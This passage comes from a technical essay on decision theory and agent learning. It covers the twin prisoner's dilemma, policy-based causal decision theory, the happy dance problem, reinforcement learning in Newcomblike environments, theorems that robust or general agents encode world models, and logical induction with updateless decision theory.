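The figure of $501,000 is a high estimate of what remaining unsigned is worth to the agent. If she realised that the predictor would probably predict her choice correctly, she would value remaining unsigned at $11,000 and would pay up to $989,000 for the contract.

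### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Soares and Fallenstein suppose that the players are identical deterministic programs that can't communicate. Each knows that the other is identical. The payoffs to one of them are:

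| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Neither program's act causes the other's. On the causal reading, the agent gives the twin some fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The twin does the same, and each gets 1. On the functional reading, setting F to "cooperate" sets both acts, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

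As in Newcomb's problem, the value of a policy can be explained causally if the choice is made early enough, which here means before the copying. A programmer who is about to write one program and duplicate it should make it cooperate, because her choice causes both acts. If she can instead edit one copy after the duplication, she should make that copy defect. The programs themselves come into existence too late to choose before the copying, and a policy that one of them adopts cannot causally influence the other. To take their similarity into account, an agent must therefore include a logical link in its model.

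Many philosophers think it is rational to defect in a prisoner's dilemma even against a perfect copy of oneself. Barnett follows David Lewis in arguing that this case and Newcomb's problem must have the same answer. A predictor could work by building a replica of the agent, putting it in the same situation and watching what it does. A twin is such a replica, and its act serves as the prediction. The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem exactly if each player gets $1,000,000 when both cooperate and $1,000 when both defect, and if a player who defects against a cooperator gets $1,001,000 while the cooperator gets nothing.

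An evidential agent also cooperates with her twin, because her cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperates too. But the same kind of inference leads her to leave the kitten alone. FDT is attractive because it is meant to take account of the correlation between her choice and her twin's while ignoring the one between her choice and the parasite.

This is harder to do when the likeness is only partial. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who acts as the agent does 90% of the time. The evidential values are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for cooperating and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 for defecting, and cooperating has the higher value whenever the rate of agreement is above 75%. But two players may agree 90% of the time because they reason in much the same way, or because a similar upbringing inclined them both toward the same choice. On the functional reading, the agent has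 a reason to cooperate in the first case but should defect in the second, where the upbringing plays the same role as the lesion. She can't tell from the rate of agreement alone which case she is in.

### A policy node in a causal graph

Barnett tries to get the results of FDT in these cases without logical links. In his policy-based causal decision theory, the graph has a node for the agent's policy, with an arrow from it to her act. In Newcomb's problem another arrow runs from the policy to the prediction, and from there to the contents of the box. A CDT agent uses the same graph but intervenes on the act, while Barnett's agent intervenes on the policy:

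EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = "does a in this problem")) × U(o)

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy affects the prediction, so she takes one box. Her policy doesn't affect whether she has termites or a lesion, so she refuses to pay the psychologist, and she smokes. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already defended one-boxing in a similar way, using a node for the decision situation as the common cause of the act and the prediction. Barnett believes the two theories are equivalent.

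Barnett accepts that an agent standing in front of the boxes would be intervening on something in her past. He argues that choosing to take one box also means choosing to have been the kind of agent who takes one box. A defender of CDT will answer that the kind of agent she was last week is as fixed as the prediction it led to.

Barnett has the same disagreement with Soares and Fallenstein over a case they call retro blackmail. A researcher obtains a program's source code and considers releasing a virus that would cost him and the program $150 each, unless the program pays him $100 to stop it. He will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. After he obtains the code but before he decides, the program can make itself unable to pay.

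According to Barnett, Soares and Fallenstein hold that an agent who chooses policies causally would not modify itself to be unable to pay. The modification can't affect the researcher's copy, so if the researcher releases the virus with probability r, the agent's expected cost is $150r if it modifies itself and $100r if it remains able to pay. Barnett replies that the policy node should represent the agent's original source code. The researcher's copy came from that code, so the node influences his decision, and the agent should make itself unable to pay.

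Barnett proposes putting the node at the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure. For a program, that is its original source code, even if someone first wrote it on paper. The thing must implement the procedure because otherwise, in a deterministic universe, the node could be the initial state of the universe, which nobody would say the agent controls.

Under this rule, what agents do in the twin prisoner's dilemma depends on how they came to be alike. Suppose a professor writes a complete algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that runs it. The node is the writing on the whiteboard, both acts are downstream of it, and the agents cooperate. If the professor instead writes only "design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students independently produce the same algorithm, each agent's node is its own student's design.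 Neither agent then has any influence over the other, and both defect. Barnett thinks the rule usefully clarifies a story that people usually leave vague. But the agents are just as alike in the second version, and each gets 1 instead of 2. Anyone who thought the likeness itself was the reason to cooperate will prefer the functional reading, which recommends cooperation in both versions.

Intervening on a policy also doesn't settle whether the agent should update on what she has learned. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent who sets the policy node refuses to pay if she fixes the coin at the result she has seen, but pays if she treats the result as unknown. Barnett chooses to ignore what the agent learns between the time of the policy node and the act, though he concedes that he has no compelling argument for doing so in this case. He bases the principle on the case of a driver stranded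 in the desert, who gets home only if she won't act on the knowledge that she is safe.

### The happy dance problem

An evidential agent seems to have less to specify, since she only has to condition on her policy. *The Happy Dance Problem*, a post about how to define updateless reasoning, shows that this isn't straightforward either, even for an agent with no uncertainty about logic or mathematics. The agent may or may not receive $1,000. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which is embarrassing and costs it the equivalent of $100. Its prior is:

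| Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | $0 |
| Money, no dance | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| Money and dance | 0.4 | $900 |

Dancing doesn't bring the money, so the agent shouldn't dance. To reach this conclusion by choosing a policy, the agent has to condition on the policy "I dance if I get the money". But its prior covers only what happens, and when no money comes, the agent neither dances nor refuses, so there is no action to compare with the policy.

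One way to fill the gap is to use the "if" of elementary logic, known as the material conditional, which counts as true whenever its first half is false. Conditioning on "if money, then dance" removes the row in which the agent gets the money and doesn't dance. The chance of money is then 0.4/0.9, and the policy is worth $400. Conditioning on "if money, then no dance" removes the row in which the agent gets the money and dances. The chance of money falls to 0.1/0.6, and the policy is worth about $167. So the agent decides to dance, because refusing seems to make the money less likely. It seems that way because the agent expected to dance if it got the money, so ruling that out removed most of the cases in which it had any.

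Another way is to leave the chance of money at 0.5 and set the probability of dancing, given the money, to 1 or 0. This correctly values dancing at $450 and not dancing at $500. But the method fails if Omega decides whether to hand over the money by predicting whether the agent would dance on seeing it, as in Newcomb's problem with a transparent box. The agent should then dance, but the method still assigns a higher value to not dancing.

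No method that uses only the three probabilities can handle both situations, because both can have the same three. The figures below are one way to fill in the details:

| | No predictor | Omega predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance that the agent is a dancer | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of money for a dancer | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of money for a non-dancer | 50% | 20% |
| Value of dancing | $450 | $720 |
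| Value of not dancing | $500 | $200 |

In each column, the probability is 0.4 for money with a dance, 0.1 for money without a dance, and 0.5 for no money. The best policy differs between columns because it also depends on whether being a dancer is correlated with getting the money, which these probabilities don't determine.

The post therefore adds statements such as "if the agent were to see the money, it would dance", which describe what the agent's code does on each possible input, and treats them as true or false even when no money comes. Without a predictor, such a statement is independent of whether the money comes, but when Omega is predicting, the two are correlated, so conditioning on the statement gives the right advice in both cases. The post concedes that the agent still has to get its beliefs about these correlations from somewhere, which makes them almost as mysterious as being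 told what follows from each policy.

One reader proposed starting from a causal model in which some nodes are labeled as under the agent's control. If the simulation inside Omega has this label, the agent takes one box, even when the box is transparent. If it doesn't, the agent may take both boxes even in the standard problem. The agent's choice then depends on the labels, as it depends on the position of Barnett's policy node, and someone has to supply the labels too.

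Another reader objected that an agent that reasons well won't dance, so its prior shouldn't have favored dancing. But with the material conditional, either expectation can be accurate. An agent that is nearly certain it will dance finds that refusing all but rules out the money, so it dances. An agent that is nearly certain it won't dance finds the reverse, so it refuses. In both cases the agent acts as it expected, but only the second gives the better result. The agent or its designer could choose the better expectation, but only by comparing what would happen under each, which again takes more than a single set of probabilities.

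The table lists what an agent has to model in each kind of case before it can compare its policies.

| Kind of case | Example | What the agent must model |
|---|---|---|
| The policy matters only through the acts it produces | Medical test | What each act causes after each observation |
| The policy changes the chance of an observation | XOR blackmail | How likely the observation is under each policy, and which facts are the same under all of them |
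| Something influences both the policy and the outcome | Smoking lesion | The direction of causation |
| A predictor has yet to examine the agent | Newcomb's problem, chosen early | The causal effect of the policy on the prediction |
| A predictor has already examined the agent | Newcomb's problem, chosen late | A logical link to the prediction, or an earlier policy node that causes both act and prediction |
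| A copy of the agent already exists | Twin prisoner's dilemma | A logical link between the two outputs, or a shared origin that counts as the policy |
| The policy concerns an observation that may never come | Happy dance | Whether what the agent would do on that observation is connected with its getting it |

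## Policies learned from experience, and when a causal model is needed

An agent that faces the same kind of decision many times can skip much of this modelling. A café owner can offer free refills one month, charge for them the next, and keep whichever policy brought in more money, without knowing why her customers behave as they do.

### Trying whole policies

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, call the café owner's method direct policy search. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a version by Tobias Glasmachers and Jürgen Schmidhuber that goes through a list of computable policies and evaluates each one by running it repeatedly in the environment. This version assumes that the task comes in episodes of limited length.

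Direct policy search can find policies that an agent who updates would reject. Imagine 1,000 rounds of the counterfactual mugging, with stakes of $10 and $100. A learner that always pays on heads ends up about $45,000 ahead, while one that always refuses ends up with nothing. A learner that tries both policies will therefore settle on paying, even if it doesn't know that anyone is predicting it. But it has to credit its winnings on tails to the policy it follows on heads. If it kept a separate average for what happens after heads, it would learn to refuse, because paying costs $10 there and refusing costs nothing.

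The method needs repetition, because a few good months may be luck. It also needs stable conditions, because the café owner can learn little from comparing May with June if a rival closed in between. The trials must be of the policy itself and last long enough for anyone who would react to the policy to notice it.

The outcomes observed under a policy also depend on how people come to follow it. In the smoking lesion case, people who choose to abstain turn out healthier than those who choose to smoke. But if a coin toss assigns the policies, the lesion can't influence who smokes, and smokers will be just as healthy as abstainers. Random assignment has the same effect as applying Pearl's *do*-operator to smoking in a causal model.

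The main drawback of testing whole policies is the number of trials. With 10 possible observations and 3 acts, trying every policy 100 times takes nearly 6 million trials, while trying each act 100 times after each observation takes only 3,000. When the conditions under which policy choice and act choice agree are met, a learner that keeps an average for each act after each observation can find the same policy with far fewer trials.

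### Environments that respond to the policy

A value-based learner works in this less demanding way. It estimates the expected return of each act in each situation, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study what such a learner does when its rewards depend directly on its policy as well as on its acts.

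The main example is a self-driving car. Its makers might test careful and aggressive driving by having the car choose between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and the careful days go better because there are fewer accidents. The makers then program all their cars to drive carefully. Once other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, they cut them off, and journeys take much longer. The makers needed to know the value of always driving carefully, but the experiment measured the value of a careful day when the car's policy is to mix the two styles.

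A small version of Newcomb's problem in the same paper has this structure. Let p be the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box, and let the opaque box be full with that same probability. One-boxing then earns 10p on average, and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. Two-boxing plays the part of careful driving, since it is better by 5 on any given occasion, whatever the agent's reputation. The policy as a whole earns

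p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. A value-based learner finds that two-boxing earns 5 more at every p, so it takes both boxes more and more often and ends up earning 5. A learner that tried each policy for long enough would see returns of 5 and 10 and keep to one box.

The outcome depends on this predictor foreseeing the policy rather than the act. If it could foresee each act with high accuracy, even when the agent randomised, the opaque box would usually be full when the agent took it alone. The value-based learner would then average more from one-boxing than from two-boxing, and would learn to take one box.

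Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it takes is a best act given that the agent follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually almost always takes an act whose estimated value is at or near the highest, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Under these assumptions, the learner can't settle on a policy that sometimes takes a worse act, because its estimates would eventually reflect the difference and it would change its behaviour.

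In this version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. In the inflation example, the only ratifiable policy is the 3% inflation that a central bank chooses at its discretion. Some problems have several ratifiable policies, and a learner may end up with a poor one. In one of the paper's games, two players who follow the same policy each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because a player who switched to A alone would usually get nothing. Choosing A one time in three is also ratifiable, but it earns only 2/3 on average.

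The result also requires the learner to keep trying every act. If it stops exploring, it can settle on any policy that makes the same choice every time, including one-boxing, because it never estimates the alternative accurately. Less exploration can therefore lead to a better policy, but only by luck.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever small changes in the policy change the outcomes only slightly. A learner may still be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a case by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man must decide whether to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted his policy and will be waiting in the city it makes him choose. If survival is worth 10, always staying and always fleeing are both worth 0. Tossing a fair coin is worth 5, and it is both the best policy and the only ratifiable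 one.

A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate can't settle on a fair coin toss. While it stays in Damascus, Aleppo comes to look better, and after it moves to Aleppo, Damascus does. A learner that only favours acts with higher estimates, and strengthens this preference over time, can do better. In one variant, going to Aleppo is worth 5 even if Death is there, so the best policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In the paper's simulations of this variant, the learner reliably found that policy if its preference strengthened slowly enough.

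More experience doesn't always lead a learner to a stable policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix the acts evenly, but a learner whose policy gets close to that mixture tends to move away from it. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never settles. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move as often as the learner does, with a penalty for losing ten times as large as the reward for winning. The learners cycled between the moves, and each cycle took longer than the one before, but they don't prove that this continues forever.

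Learners that assign values to whole policies don't have this problem. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work shows that such learners usually converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. To save trials, a learner could also predict a policy's return from its description, but Bell and colleagues leave open how practical that is. They expect most real environments to respond mainly to acts, so they hope to extend value-based learning with ways to detect and correct its failures.

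### A universal agent with no model of its environment

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, keeps a weighted list of possible environments, adjusts the weights as it observes more, and plans using the whole list. No computer could run it. According to Kim and Lee, every established agent with a comparable proof of optimality also relied on a model of its environment. Their own agent, AIQI, predicts only its future reward, not how its environment works. For each available act, it estimates the total reward it will get over a fixed number of steps if it takes that act and then continues as usual. It takes the act with the highest estimate, except that a small, fixed share of its choices are random.

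Kim and Lee prove that for any margin ε, one can choose AIQI's settings so that, with probability 1, its expected return eventually stays within ε of the best possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the proof requires the agent to choose at random at most once in 10,000 steps. The theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes.

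It also rests on a strong assumption, called a grain of truth. AIQI's predictor is a weighted mixture of hypotheses about its returns, and the true hypothesis must be one of them. But the agent's returns depend on its policy, which depends on the predictor, so the mixture must include a correct description of an agent that uses that same mixture. Kim and Lee point out that a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, would make this possible.

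The theorem is consistent with the failures of value-based learning in Newcomb's problem because it covers environments that respond to the history of acts and observations, while the predictor in that problem responds to the policy itself.

AIQI also has to learn from its own behaviour. Suppose a cure requires two drugs in succession, and the agent studies the records of doctors who gave the second drug to only 1 in 100 of the patients who had taken the first. Under the doctors' policy, starting the first drug rarely led to a cure, so AIQI would not learn to start it. An agent with a model of the environment could learn from the few patients who received both drugs that the combination works. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fall well short of the best policy when it learns from another agent's behaviour, even in cases where AIXI would find that policy.

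### When records mislead

Records can also mislead about a single act. Imagine a hospital with records of 200 patients, half of them severe cases. Its doctors treated 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones:

| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 | 45 (50%) | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Mild | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| All patients | 100 | 54 (54%) | 100 | 75 (75%) |

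Overall, the treated patients recovered less often than the untreated ones, yet the treatment helped both groups. The treated patients did worse because most of them were severe cases. Severity is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. To compare policies, the hospital has to apply each one to the same mix of patients:

Treat everyone: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

Treat no one: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%

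Under the doctors' own policy, 129 of the 200 patients (64.5%) recovered. An administrator who looked only at the bottom row and banned the treatment would lower the recovery rate by nearly 10 percentage points.

The 54% figure comes from conditioning on treatment, which uses the share of severe cases among *treated* patients, while the 70% figure comes from intervening, which uses their share among *all* patients. An administrator who follows evidential decision theory can still get the right answer if she knows that her new policy, unlike the doctors' choices, does not depend on how ill each patient is.

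The same numbers would support the opposite policy if they had come about differently. Suppose the doctors had chosen whom to treat at random, and the rows recorded whether a patient had a high or mild fever a week *later*. The treatment would then raise the chance of a high fever from 10% to 90%. Because the fever would be an effect of the treatment, the bottom row would give the right comparison, and the hospital should treat no one.

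Someone who has only the 200 records can't tell which story is true, however she analyzes them. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves a similar limit for AI agents that simulate the results of their options before choosing. A simulation depends only on the information that went into it, so the agent's decision can't be better than the best one that information supports.

The hospital can settle the question either by finding out what came first or by running a trial. If the first story is true and a coin toss decides which patients get the treatment, about 70% of the treated patients and about 55% of the others will recover, even if nobody records how severe the cases were. With 100 patients in each group, the better policy would show the higher recovery rate about 99% of the time.

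### The Lucas critique

Assigning acts at random isn't always enough, as the self-driving car showed. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. At the time, economists predicted the effects of new policies by estimating from past data how quantities such as inflation and employment moved together. Lucas objected that these patterns come from people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy they expect. A new policy can therefore change the patterns used to predict its effects.

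In the inflation model, for instance, suppose the central bank has aimed at 0% for years and has missed by a point in either direction at random. A statistician would correctly find that an extra point of inflation brings extra employment worth 6. She might then calculate that 3% inflation would bring a benefit of 18 at a cost of 9. But once the bank adopts 3% as its policy and the public comes to expect it, the benefit disappears and the cost remains. Her data had no confounder, since the misses were random, but every miss surprised the public, so her estimate doesn't apply to inflation that the public expects.

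One remedy is to model whatever stays the same when the policy changes, such as what people want and how they form their expectations. Another is to try the new policy openly until people's expectations have adjusted to it. This is practical for a café owner, but a country can't try many monetary policies for several years each.

### What robust behaviour reveals

A causal model lets an agent work out how to act in conditions it has never experienced. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether an agent could cope with such conditions without a causal model. They give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where every patient has received the same treatment. She knows about the treatment but has to make good decisions without experimenting first.

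Their theorem describes the environment as a causal graph with probabilities. The agent must do well after any change that sets or shifts a variable regardless of the other variables' values, and after any random mixture of such changes. It knows which change has occurred. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor only makes a forecast, and that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. For almost all such tasks, the agent's best policies under all these changes are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that influences its utility.

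The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the doctor bets on whether a patient will recover, and always makes the better bet. Someone tells her that the patient has received the treatment with probability λ, and that otherwise something has happened that rules out recovery. If q is the chance of recovery when everyone gets the treatment, this patient's chance is λ × q, and she will bet on recovery once λ × q exceeds one half. If she switches at λ = 0.714, then q must be 0.5/0.714, or 70%. We can therefore calculate the effect of treating everyone from her bets, which we could not do from the hospital's records alone.

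If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. When the shortfall in expected utility is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find nearly optimal policies under these changes. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose acts do change their environment, such as a factory robot that moves tools and transforms products.

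### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each act has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. The agent accepts goals that consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

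√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method again relies on choices between two options. Suppose a robot must push a door 100 times, and the door opens on 70% of pushes. Before it starts, the robot must commit to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above 70, so we can estimate the probability from the value of k at which it switches. For P = 0.7 and an agent that makes no mistakes, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.1 if the agent can handle 43 subgoals, and at most 0.01 if it can handle 4,201.

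The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The method may still work when its assumptions fail. They tested it on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 acts. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the formula useless, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

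Neither theorem requires the agent to consult an explicit internal model. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that the policy determines the answers the model would give. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that looked up good responses to every goal in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem just as well as one that reasons about causes. The term *world model* is also loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to everything from learned simulators to video generators.

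### Replies and extensions

Several papers have since weakened the assumptions of the 2025 theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to randomise and to see only part of its environment. Estimates from a randomising agent are less accurate, and the result requires the agent's chance of success to be more than half the best possible. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) also covers partly hidden environments, but assumes that an experimenter can reset the environment and question the agent again.

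In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of tests. He shows that its policy then approximately reveals what each act would cause, but not what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently. In the hospital example, 50% of severe patients recover with treatment and 30% without. The treatment might save 20% of them and harm nobody, or it might save 50% and harm 30%. The hospital can maximise recoveries without knowing which is true, so even perfect treatment decisions won't reveal it. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

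Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural and consider an agent that maximises a single reward. They represent complete ignorance about the environment by a uniform prior. Learning which policy is optimal then provides exactly n × log₂(m) bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of acts. With 20 states and 5 acts, this is about 46 bits, just enough to specify one of the possible policies. A full description of the environment would need 1,900 independent probabilities. A learner that finds the best policy for one goal by trial and error may therefore contain very little information about how its environment works.

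AIQI maximises one reward, so the theorem about agents with many goals doesn't apply to it, which helps to explain how it can do without a model. Kim and Lee conclude that near-optimal behaviour in the long run doesn't require an explicit world model. A model becomes more useful when the goal or the environment changes, because the agent can use it to calculate a new policy without a new round of trials.

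The 2025 theorem and its extensions assume that an environment responds to what the agent does. If the chance of an outcome also depends on the agent's policy, as with the self-driving car, each act no longer has a single transition probability that an observer could recover. A fleet of cars could learn by trial to drive more assertively, and do better, without representing the other drivers' expectations. But someone who meets Omega once, after the coin has landed, has no earlier trials to learn from, so she has to work out from what she already knows how her policy is connected to Omega's prediction.

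## Uncertainty about logic and computation

Someone who meets Omega after the coin has landed needs time to work out how her policy is connected to Omega's prediction. Her probabilities change as she thinks, although she observes nothing new. An updateless agent sets aside what it has observed when it evaluates its options, but it must also decide which of its own conclusions to set aside.

### Why thinking is a kind of updating

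*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons why a woman who knows a computer's program may be unsure of its output. The output may depend on a coin toss she didn't see, whose result she can't work out by thinking, or on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, which she could work out but hasn't.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. In elementary logic, a true statement follows from any statement. So if the digit is 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain about the digit. An agent that meets this requirement perfectly has no mathematics left to learn. I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

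Philosophers have looked for a decision theory that makes more realistic demands on agents. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent an agent's state of mind by a family of probability functions, each used for a different kind of choice. As her attention shifts, new obvious logical facts become available to her, and she maximises expected utility using the facts available at the time.

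Suppose that Omega uses this digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for money if it is odd. An ideal agent's prior already includes the answer, so if the digit is odd, it sees no other branch in which paying could help, and it refuses. A more limited agent was once unsure of the digit and could have made its plan then. If it treats the result of its calculation like an observation, it will pay.

The agent has to disregard the digit but keep the rest of what it has worked out. It needs arithmetic to compare $10 with $100, and it needs to have done some reasoning to understand Omega's offer.

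### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction gives an agent probabilities that improve as it thinks. Each statement corresponds to a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The definition has four parts:

- The *deductive process* is a slow theorem prover that adds to a list of proved statements each day.
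- The *market* is a computable series of price lists, one for each day.
- A *trader* is a strategy that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell.
- A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

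For example, suppose the market always sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. If the theorem prover proves the statement on day 20, the trader has never risked more than $10. From then on the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. If there is a proof that at least one of two statements is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5, and together those shares are worth at least $10.

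Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and they give an algorithm for one. Most of its useful properties follow from one argument. If an efficient program could find a pattern that the prices didn't reflect, a trader could use the pattern to make money indefinitely, so the prices must eventually reflect it.

For instance, every price must converge. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and statements that contradict them at $0.

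The market can also price theorems accurately before the theorem prover proves them. If a quick program produces a series of theorems with increasingly long proofs, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof won't appear for centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to trust the next ones. When no efficient program can find a pattern, the price reflects how often similar statements are true. For example, if late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

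*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve properties that people have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors to have two of these properties, and the other ten follow from those two. The two are that a computer can run the inductor and that efficient traders can't exploit it.

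A statement can refer to its own price, for example by being true exactly when that price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring orders to change continuously with prices, so some price always balances the orders. An agent that has beliefs about its own decisions needs a similar safeguard, because its decisions depend on those beliefs.

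### Early beliefs and the missing prior

These guarantees all concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if, for any margin of error, there is a day N after which the price of the nth statement on day n is always within that margin. They put no limit on how late N can be. The prices on the first million days could be nearly anything, since a trader can't make an unlimited profit in a limited number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", and point out that it doesn't select which questions to work on.

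The inductor's early prices are a particular problem for an updateless agent. If the agent's prior is the inductor's state on the first day, its judgements will be basically arbitrary, as Demski and colleagues observe. The agent can't easily reconstruct a better prior from a later state, because an inductor doesn't change its prices by conditioning on one identifiable fact at a time.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a game that shows what such an agent can lose. The agent learns a bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then takes either $5 or $10. A powerful predictor doesn't know the bit yet. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 on seeing a 0. Here are the values of two policies:

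Always take $10: $10

Take $10 on a 1 and $5 on a 0: 0.5 × $110 + 0.5 × $5 = $57.50

An agent that decides after learning the bit always takes the $10. If it sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0, and if it sees a 0, it has already missed the reward.

The post compares this with keeping secrets and playing poker. A person with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer certain questions, so that her refusal reveals nothing when she does have a secret. An agent with an ordinary prior over the bit can easily choose the better policy. The obstacle in the post's title is that nobody knew how to do the same with the results of a logical inductor's own computations.

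### UDT 2 and the decision to stop thinking

Dai encountered a similar problem in 2011, before anyone had defined logical inductors. Two agents that follow UDT, A and B, play a prisoner's dilemma, and B has far more computing time. While B works out the consequences of its options, it may simulate A and learn A's move. B then sees no reason to cooperate, since nothing it does will change that move. If A can foresee this, it has no reason to cooperate either, so B's extra computing time leaves both agents worse off.

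His proposal, UDT 2, makes two changes to the earlier versions. The agent's options are now programs that it could turn itself into, and the time it spends thinking before it does so is part of what it evaluates. It proceeds as follows:

1. A component that estimates probabilities for mathematical statements runs continuously and improves its estimates.
2. At intervals the agent interrupts it and asks, for each program T, what would follow if the agent became T now.
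3. The agent becomes the T with the highest expected utility. One of the candidates is "keep thinking until the next interruption".

The agent stops thinking when it expects that more thinking would do more harm than good. In the prisoner's dilemma, A might turn itself into a program K, which simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both become K before a deadline. If B then simulates A, it learns that A will defect unless B becomes K too, so learning this no longer leads B to defect.

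UDT 2 can also handle the case of two numbered copies that each get $10 if they choose differently. Both can become the program "choose A if my number is 1, otherwise choose B". Dai was not very happy with the theory, and he left open how to formulate it precisely. UDT 2 also rewards agents for settling their policies early, which can lead to a race to commit first.

### Early policy selection

Abram Demski, the first author of the tiling paper, proposed a simpler method in 2017 in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. It uses a logical inductor and fixes the stopping point in advance. Let n be the time at which the agent acts, and let f(n) be some much earlier time. If f(n) is the square root of n, for instance, an agent that acts at time 10,000 chooses its policy at time 100. The steps are:

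1. Run the inductor until time f(n).
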